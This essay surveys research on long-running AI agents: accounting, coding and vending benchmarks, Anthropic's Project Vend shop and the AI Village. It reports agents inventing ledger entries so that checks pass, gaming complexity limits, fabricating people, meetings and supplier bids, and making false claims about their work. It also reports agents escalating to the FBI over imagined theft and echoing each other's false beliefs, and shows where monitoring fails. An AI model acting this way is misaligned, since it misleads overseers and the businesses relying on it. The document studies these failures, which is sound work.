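Only 16% of the models' runs lasted the full 132 months, while both professionals survived. GPT-5.4 looked into the company's position at the start and then did nothing in 99% of months. For more than two simulated years it reasoned from the same ageing information, then stopped engaging until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made many forecasts but never closed the books.

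Closing the books more often was not enough to save a company. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them in 26% of its actions and survived one run in five, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 28% and survived four in five. The professionals also raised money early, before the simulated economy worsened. There were only two of them, and they may have closed the books so often because they already had enough cash and nothing more urgent to do. Still, the models that never checked the books could not discover that their picture of the company was out of date.

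### Gene names that became dates

Silent errors in records are much older than AI agents. Biologists often publish lists of genes as spreadsheet files, and some genes have names that resemble dates. When someone enters SEPT2 or MARCH1 in Microsoft Excel, the program may convert it to "2-Sep" or "1-Mar". The rest of the file looks normal, and any copy of the list will contain the same error.

Researchers described the problem in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004. Twelve years later, Ziemann and colleagues measured its extent in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*. Their program scanned 35,175 Excel files accompanying papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 and found gene lists in 3,597 papers. They opened every file the program flagged and confirmed errors in 704 of those papers, or 19.6%. The share was above 20% in several journals, including *Nature* and *Nature Genetics*.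 Journals with more citations per paper tended to have more affected lists, possibly because their papers came with more and larger data files.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that the errors had not declined after the 2016 survey publicised them. Of 11,117 papers with gene lists, 3,436 (30.9%) contained errors. The newer program recognised more kinds of damage, so the rise from 19.6% does not show that authors had become more careless. For example, the earlier scan had missed gene names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. This happens because Excel stores a date internally as a count of days, so 2 September 2016 is 42615.

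The errors were still appearing in 2022, 18 years after the first report. The developers of *Gene Updater*, a web tool that repairs damaged names, examined files published that June and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names. Their tool could repair most of the 28 files, but it failed on those that contained "Mar-01" or "Mar-02" without any other description of the gene. "Mar-01" may originally have been either of two different genes, MARCH1 or MARC1, and those files contain nothing to identify which one.

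These are percentages of papers, so a list of thousands with one bad name counts the same as a list with dozens of bad names. They show how long an error can survive in published data, even in peer-reviewed journals, but not how often it led another researcher to a wrong conclusion.

### Which checks an agent cannot satisfy by rewriting

The gene errors are in some ways easier to catch than the agents' false entries. Excel converts the same names in the same way each time, and a column of gene names should contain no dates, so a short program can find most of the damage. Of the files that the program flagged in the 2016 survey, 987 had confirmed errors and ten were sound. The spreadsheet also doesn't react to being scanned. The errors lasted because authors and journals did not run such a scan before publication.

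In AccountingBench, the check ran every month, but the model could change the ledger and try again until the totals agreed. After enough attempts, a pass shows only that the model has found entries with the right sum. The check would have been more informative if the models had not known about it or could not respond to it. A Penrose team member noted that accounting makes it easy to reward a model for intermediate steps during training, but rewarding it for reconciled totals could teach it to produce false entries that reconcile.

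For a stricter check, the harness could require each cash entry in the ledger to match a different line of the bank's own data, with the same date and amount. The false $1,800 refund would then fail because the bank has no such payment. This works only if the agent cannot edit the bank data or the matching program. Locking each month after a person has approved it would also stop the agent from altering old entries to explain new differences.

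The agent also needs to be allowed to leave a difference unexplained. Accountants can put such an amount in a suspense account, which holds it as unresolved until they return to it. An agent that can record "$1,800, cause unknown" and pass it to the clerk has less reason to invent a refund. *FinBalance* suggests that the wording of the check matters, because feedback that mentions only a difference steers a model towards removing it. A harness could first prompt the model to check whether the documents conflict, but Tumpati and colleagues did not test this.

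None of this would have caught the hosting cost or the law firm's $23,500, since both payments were real and matched the bank's records. Somebody has to compare the category with the invoice or the contract. Public Accountant describes a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner with no loss of quality. They remained responsible for the books and spent part of the time they saved on client communication and quality checks. In AccountingBench, no person corrected the ledger between months.

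## Codebases that agents extend step by step

An agent can fake a ledger more easily than a program, because a test can run the program and compare its output with the right answer. In the Microsoft experiment, Python code was the only kind of document that nearly all models preserved through 20 edits. But those edits ended by restoring the file to its original state, whereas an agent that works on a program for months keeps adding to it. Each addition has to fit code that the agent wrote earlier, and that code can pass every test while becoming harder to change.

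### Starting from the agent's own code

Most coding benchmarks start every task from clean code. Researchers give the agent a snapshot of an existing project and one bug or feature to work on, run the tests and discard the result. An agent that solves the task with a clumsy shortcut gets full marks, because nobody builds on the shortcut. Some benchmarks set a series of linked tasks but replace the agent's code with a correct solution before each new task.

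In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026), an agent starts each problem with an empty folder and receives a new specification at each checkpoint. It then extends the code it has already written, working in a new session with no access to the earlier conversation. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in all. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as which commands it accepts and what it prints. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests.

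In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules directly into the search function has to rework it for the second version and again for the fifth, while an agent that keeps each language in a separate component can add components.

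### Measuring tangled and repeated code

The first of the benchmark's two measures, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it is 1 for a function with no decisions and rises with each "if". Orlanski and colleagues combine this with length:

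mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the supplier agent writes a small program with three functions (the figures are invented).

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the register | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Write the register | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Calculate due dates | 9 | 36 | 54 |

No function is above 10, so erosion is 0. The agent then adds a rule for foreign suppliers inside the third function, which grows to a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, with a mass of 84. Erosion is now

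84 / (16 + 25 + 84) = 0.67

If the agent had put the new rule in a separate function with a complexity of 4, erosion would have stayed at 0. The example shows two weaknesses of the measure. It jumps when a function crosses the threshold, and splitting a function lowers it even if the program contains as many decisions as before.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

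verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 patterns for wasteful code. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful or copied, and a line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 50 copied ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10) / 200 = 0.35.

### The trend over the checkpoints

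None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an agent that never repairs a mistake fails every later checkpoint. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints, and it passed the tests of core functions at 66.8%.

Across the models, the share of checkpoints with working core functions fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

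In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool over eight checkpoints. The tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python component to read the user's options. By the last version, the agent had replaced this component with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, and it never wrote a shared function for them.

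The researchers ran the same measures on 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each.

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

Human code also gets worse, but more slowly. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, partly because the steps being compared are unequal. A checkpoint adds whole features, while a sampled change to an old project may be a small fix. The researchers also wrote the patterns for wasteful code partly to capture habits typical of agents, which biases the verbosity score against agents.

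### Prompting for quality

Orlanski and colleagues then tested two prompts that asked for better code. One listed bad habits to avoid ("anti-slop"), and the other told the agent to write a plan first. The table shows the results for the anti-slop prompt.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Checkpoints passed, plain prompt | Checkpoints passed, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
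| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The prompts made agents' code cleaner at the start but did much less to slow its decline, which still averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with code that improved from start to finish under the anti-slop prompt. The harness repeated the prompt at each checkpoint, so the decline does not come from losing the instruction between sessions, as can happen when a harness compacts a long session. The two prompts also raised costs by about 12% on average. GPT-5.5 went from passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints to passing 18, a drop of 5.6 percentage points, which suggests that the cleaner code came with some loss of correctness.

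### One codebase across many milestones

SlopCodeBench's pass rates may have fallen because of problems in the agent's earlier code or because later checkpoints are harder. Separating these causes requires a second run in which the agent starts each late task from correct code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using a stretch of history from each of seven open-source projects. It grouped the changes into 98 milestones, each a coherent goal averaging 570 lines of code. In the independent setting, the agent started each milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous setting, it built on its own code through all of a project's 9 to 23 milestones.

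Leading models scored above 80% in the independent setting. In the continuous setting, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Orlanski and colleagues cite this as pass rates falling from 80% to 38%, but the figures compare two settings, not an early stage with a late one, and neither is a pass rate. The score combines two quantities:

recall = required new tests that now pass / all required new tests

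precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent fixes 14 of the new tests and breaks 28 of the old, its recall is 82%, its precision is 15/43, or 35%, and its score is 49%, although it broke fewer than 0.5% of the old tests. Breaking a small share of the old tests can therefore lower the score sharply. No model in the continuous setting got every test right on more than 13.4% of the milestones.

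The independent runs show that the milestones were not too hard in themselves. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from the real code and 21.1% when it started from its own. The agents kept delivering new features at a steady rate until the end of a project, but they increasingly failed to keep old features working.

To see how this happened, Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later milestones of Claude Opus 4.6's runs. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. Some of this is accumulation, since an unrepaired fault keeps failing the same test. But buggy code also often stopped later tests from running at all, and milestones that depended on many earlier ones scored lower. In the last tenth of a project, some agents took far more steps on a milestone than they needed when starting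 it from clean code, and others gave up early.

### Why the tests pass

The tests in Deng's study could detect the damage because features stopped working. Tests like these don't detect duplication or tangled structure, because the program still does what it should.

Suppose the supplier agent needs an invoice's due date in three places: the payment run, a monthly report and the reminder emails. It copies the calculation into each, and all the tests pass. The next month, the company decides to move weekend due dates to Monday. The agent, in a new session, finds and changes only two of the copies. The tests still pass unless one of them checks weekend dates in the third place. A single shared function would have needed one change. Tangled functions cause similar trouble, because an agent that edits one of 92 paths can easily affect another.

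This is a long-standing view in software engineering, but the benchmarks give only weak support for its last step, that bad structure makes later work harder. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether a program's erosion predicted results at the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.018) and a small one with cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Programs that agents write in at most eight steps may be too small for bad structure to matter much, or agents may cope with tangled code better than people do.

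### AI-written code in real projects

Field studies cover longer periods and larger programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers can review before it is merged.

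By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI tools caused a 1.46-fold increase. Quality appeared to hold. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were not unusually likely to open a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code.

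These measures detect changes that visibly break something within days or weeks. A developer has no reason to revert a working feature just because its code is repetitive, and the researchers state that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Although the study spans 28 months, developers had only a few months to build on most of the AI-written code, because the AI-written share of pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, reaching about 90% by the end.

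*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Code becomes more complex as it grows, but complexity rose even after the researchers accounted for the speed of development. They also estimated that projects with more warnings and complexity later developed more slowly, an effect that the benchmarks could not show.

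The Cursor study could not count the bugs that reached users. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers analyzed them in August 2025, so they could follow most projects for a year at most. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. The models were also much weaker than today's.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because one looked for sudden failures and the other for slow decay. They do not establish whether the decay would be as large with newer tools or in a company with more reviewers. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which the company study cites, found no penalty when developers later extended code that others had written with AI help.

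### Feedback and clean-up

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested a way to stop the decay while the agent works, using four newer models on 35 of SlopCodeBench's problems. Each time the agent changed code, a program measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with a complexity above 6, with a request to bring them below that limit. A control group received the same request without the measurements.

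With the reminder alone, erosion at the last checkpoint was 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so newer models do not all avoid the problem. With the measurements, it was close to zero for all four and never rose above 0.022 at any checkpoint. The measurements therefore kept erosion nearly flat across checkpoints, which the quality prompts had mostly failed to do. The reminder alone also lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38 compared with no message, and it accounted for most of the improvement with Haiku.

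Part of the improvement is cosmetic. An agent can satisfy a limit on each function by splitting a long function into pieces that it uses only once. When the researchers merged such pieces back in both groups, only 8% to 18% of the difference between the groups remained for the three models other than Haiku. These models' programs still had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so the code also became somewhat simpler.

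On SlopCodeBench, adding complexity reports and test-coverage reports had no detectable effect on correctness. The share of hidden tests passed changed by −1.7 points, with a margin of error from −3.6 to +0.1. Chapados and colleagues note that the newer models already pass nearly all the tests on this benchmark, which leaves little room for improvement. They expect simpler code to help over longer projects, but this has not yet been shown.

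The coverage reports listed changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run. On their own, the reports did not improve correctness, and they raised erosion on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models. In Deng's study, the models that did best ran tests moderately often. GPT-5.2-Codex, which rarely ran tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran them excessively, both scored lower. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly without running tests. These are associations and may not be causal, since a struggling agent may also test differently.

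The traditional remedy for decay is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Telling an agent to refactor achieves little. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested repeated requests to do so and found that only 7.2% to 20.6% of the resulting changes were recognised structural operations, such as moving code or extracting a function. The agents added more than they consolidated, and sometimes added and removed the same pieces in turn. A weekly instruction to tidy up could therefore leave a codebase larger than before. Nobody appears to have tested clean-up at fixed intervals on a program that agents keep extending.

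Refactoring agents do better when they can measure the result. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents given a plain prompt typically made one set of edits, often mostly renaming, and stopped. Agents with a tool that scored code health would split a large function, check the score and split it further. In one session, the score fell from 8.95 to 7.83 after the first change and rose to 9.24 after the second, so an agent that runs out of time halfway may leave the code worse than before.

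Tests are a weak check on large clean-ups because the old code already passes them. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) covers migrations, in which an agent must move a whole project to a different set of underlying technologies. Because an agent can pass a fixed set of tests by keeping or copying the old code, the benchmark also checks separately that the migration took place. Six other agents then get an hour each to find differences in behaviour between the old and new versions.

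### Less human review

A human reviewer can notice a third copy of the same calculation, but reviewers see a shrinking share of the code. At the company with 802 developers, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

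Human review varies more in other codebases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests made without AI throughout the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. In another set of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

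None of these studies measured how much decay a careful reviewer prevents. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track which code people no longer read.

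## Agents that run a shop for weeks

Unlike a program or a ledger, a shop changes between the agent's checks as deliveries arrive, stock sells and customers ask for refunds. The agent has to work out the state of the business from emails, stock counts and its own history, and one wrong conclusion can affect its decisions for weeks.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up products and wholesalers, orders by email, and instructs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the product range, the weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot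 pay the fee for ten days in a row.

A typical run uses about 25 million tokens, but the model receives only the latest 30,000 at a time. The harness drops older text without summarising it. To make up for this, the agent has a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database searchable by meaning, all without size limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day and never read one back.

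The researchers ran each model five times and counted its cash and unsold stock at the end. One person also played for five hours with the same instructions.

| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
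| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The same model with the same instructions could run a thriving business or sell nothing. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's average daily sales and noticed that its sales rose at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. Yet only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500. The human sold far less than Sonnet's average but thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts, though the human's single run cannot confirm this.

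### From a delivery date to the FBI

Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived because the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email had come. The simulation often delivered them later that day, so when the agent told its helper to stock the machine in the morning, the helper reported an error. The agent then looked for something to blame. Checking again that afternoon would have solved the problem.

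In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, this error led to several others. The agent could not stock the machine, so it sold nothing. It then misremembered the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team and sent an urgent appeal to an executive team, neither of which existed, and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close it, so the $2 daily fee continued. Because the agent believed the business was shut, it treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only the police could deal with it. By its own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

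These errors compounded. A fee charged by a closed business would be suspicious, but by the time the agent acted on the later claims, it had stopped testing the early ones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock for an order only once, before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that the wholesaler had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and later one second's notice. After 77 days its claim had reached $30,926.50, most of it for alleged "total business destruction", and in a later document it put the damages at $54,520.50. The goods were in its storage, but writing the letters did not lead it to check again.

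The agent's own letters probably helped the claim persist. The agent could see only 30,000 tokens of history, so its context would soon have held many angry letters and little about the original delivery. Earlier experiments on instruction drift suggest that models tend to continue in the style of their own past output. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by deleting the letters and letting the agent continue.

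### Runs that recovered and runs that did not

The worst o3-mini run also began with a delivery that had not arrived. Later the model started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, so the harness did not execute them. It wrote that it was moving to the next day, was prompted to use its tools, and wrote the same thing again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245 it declared that the business had failed, and for hundreds of messages it did nothing useful. It then began to write a story about itself, in which a listless agent opens its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock. It tried again, the helper filled the machine, and sales resumed. The email had been available for a long time, and the agent seems to have compared the dates by luck.

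### Does a full window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down when their history first filled the 30,000-token window. For each model, they compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet's window filled on day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input cannot fully explain the breakdowns.

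The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would prove little, since a model that writes less each day fills its window later and also uses up its 2,000 messages more slowly.

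Two models stopped selling before the context window filled, three stopped within a week afterwards, and four stopped between 14 and 51 days afterwards. This timing doesn't fit well with a sudden failure when the window fills, although the figures are averages over five runs and could hide such a failure in some runs. A full window could still do harm in another way, because from then on the harness discards emails that the agent could use to notice its mistake.

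The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with the larger windows, which is consistent with context rot, but its business also declined with the smallest.

### A simulated year in 2026

The models in that paper are now old, and the most dramatic failures have become rare. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund says that early models "crashed out" and that newer ones "survive the full year all the time". He is referring to a second version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores agents by their bank balance after a simulated year.

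According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led the rankings in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs of 60 to 100 million tokens each. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for a contest between several models, but that figure comes from the runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times Opus 5's average, but no person has played the full year to confirm this.

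Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but behaved better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while setting its record. Those faults are serious, but they differ from the earlier problem of losing track of the business.

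A year-end balance also doesn't show why an agent earns so little. The agent might set slightly wrong prices every day, or manage well until a mistake in month seven. To address this, *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores separate parts of the work and tracks how performance changes over time.

### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which the staff named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs employees did the physical work. Claudius kept notes on balances and expected cash flow.

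Claudius invented details early on, and for a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. It also lost money, most sharply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes, a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

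On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

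Claudius then used the date, 1 April, to explain its behavior. It wrote in its notes that it had met with security staff, who told it that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

Claudius replaced one false belief with another and recorded the new one in its notes. Anthropic does not report whether anyone removed the entry, and does not know what set off the episode or why it ended. Outside correction usually helps, but here it made things worse at first. The case resembles Gemini's recovery in the simulation, where the agent also recovered through a story, but two odd cases are too few to suggest a method.

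### The second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful shop with branches in New York and London. Weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and changed much else at the same time.

It rates a compulsory procedure among the most useful changes. Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had offered a low price and an optimistic date. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, and both became more realistic. The stock list now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a customer database kept track of orders. All these measures let the agent look up facts in a record when it needs them instead of recalling them.

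A second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents spent hours exchanging increasingly exalted messages on themes such as "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the manager had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model. An agent that made custom clothing did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

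All of this is the company's own interpretation. It made the changes at overlapping times and had no comparison shop, and customers had meanwhile grown tired of pressing for deals. A stronger model might account for most of the improvement.

### Poor judgement or a bad history

Many of the shop failures had nothing to do with how long the agent had been running. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of technology companies, none of which made a meaningful profit. During a "happy hour", one agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. A tester could find such errors in an afternoon by sending the same requests to a new copy of the agent. The same is true of quoting a price for metal cubes without checking their cost.

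Other failures depend on what happened earlier in the run. Claudius abolished discounts and then brought them back, which could only happen over several days. In the happy-hour case, the agent was also rating each customer's "trust" and "business" out of ten in every message, because a customer had once asked it to. Andon Labs observed that it seemed to prioritize these ratings over profit. A new copy without that request in its history might have bargained harder.

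In Vending-Bench, a test of two or three simulated days could show that an agent misreads a delivery date, but the tester has to let it run longer to learn whether it then checks its stock or writes to the FBI.

Andon Labs also saw agents use more and more extravagant language as they exchanged messages with themselves and each other. After waiting half an hour for an answer about refunds, one chief-executive agent filled its reasoning with "nuclear" catastrophes and created many pointless notes and tasks. The company writes that this tendency "seemingly grows over time", an impression from reading logs rather than a measurement. In extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

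These errors are also harder to catch with automatic monitoring. Andon Labs has other models watch the agents, but to save money each watcher sees only a short stretch of messages. It often cannot verify a claim about an order because the evidence lies outside that stretch. The company therefore also periodically gives a reasoning model long sections of the history. When an agent went astray, a reminder about profit and feasibility from staff or a friendly customer often corrected it. For example, the happy hour ended after somebody questioned whether the shop could afford it.

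Most field accounts of AI shops are single cases reported by the operator, and the machines stood in offices where people tried to trick them several times a day. One machine ran in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters wrote their own account. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke buying things like a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. This confirms the agent's poor judgement independently of the operator, but the reporters were also trying to mislead it.

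### Larger shops

Andon Labs has since moved on to staffed stores and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In April 2026 an agent named Luna was running Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human employees and a three-year lease. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that the shop had not yet made a profit, which is normal for a new business, and suggests that publicity may have been the main aim. Luna repeatedly ordered candles, perhaps because it lost track of earlier orders or because it overestimated demand. Finding out which would require its order history and stock records.

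OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A language model wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

### False beliefs in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village can mislead each other, whereas a shopkeeper agent mostly misleads itself. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started this public experiment in 2025. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that several agents share a goal and a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory files. According to *The best lack all conviction*, the project reached its 230th day on 17 November 2025, when the agents were working four hours each weekday.

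In one early project, the agents had to organise an event, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes AI Digest's account, in which the other agents agreed with o3 until all of them believed the list existed. They wasted more than eight hours on it. AI Digest blames the agents' readiness to agree with each other, so the claim probably spread through the conversation. It is unclear whether any of them also saved it in a memory file. Trying to open the list would have exposed the mistake at once, but each agent had several others confirming the claim. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation, although it all came from one message.

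In a later case that was harder to check, Claude Opus 4.5 came to believe that someone had hacked it, and GLM-5.2, another company's model, treated the claim as genuine, according to floomf2653 in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. The writer, who follows the project from outside, thinks that GLM-5.2 was already looking for a pattern that the story seemed to fit, and that its error then spread to other agents. This is one observer's interpretation, but it suggests that a second model, even one from another developer, is not always a safeguard if it starts from the first agent's account instead of the logs.

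## Tracing and undoing a bad memory

Anyone with access to an agent's notes can delete a false one, such as Claudius's record of a security meeting that never took place. Undoing the note's effects is harder, because by the time somebody finds it, the agent may have written other notes and placed orders based on it. People can find those only if the harness recorded enough to trace them back to the false note.

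### One wrong address over 17 days

Suppose the supplier agent also sends faulty parts back to suppliers. On day 3 it reads an email in which Hartmann asks for one box to go to a repair workshop in Kassel, and it stores Kassel as Hartmann's returns address, which should be Hamburg. On day 20 Hartmann's accounts department asks what happened to a box the agent sent on day 8. The diagram, which engineers call a dependency graph, shows what the agent has based on the address by then, with each item below the one it depends on.

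```
Email about one box (day 3)
└── Note: Hartmann's returns go to Kassel (day 3)
    ├── Note: returns to Hartmann arrive the next day (day 6)
    │   └── Rule: send them one day before the claim deadline (day 9)
    ├── Courier order: one box to Kassel (day 8, delivered)
    ├── Note: returns to Hartmann need no customs form (day 12)
    │       also rests on Hartmann's contract (day 1)
    └── Courier order: one box to Kassel (for day 22, waiting)
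```

The customs note is true, because the contract also shows that Hartmann is a German company. The next-day note and the deadline rule are false, since a parcel to Hamburg takes two days. At 20 notes a day, the rate used earlier, the agent has written 340 notes since the start of day 3, and three of them are wrong because of the email.

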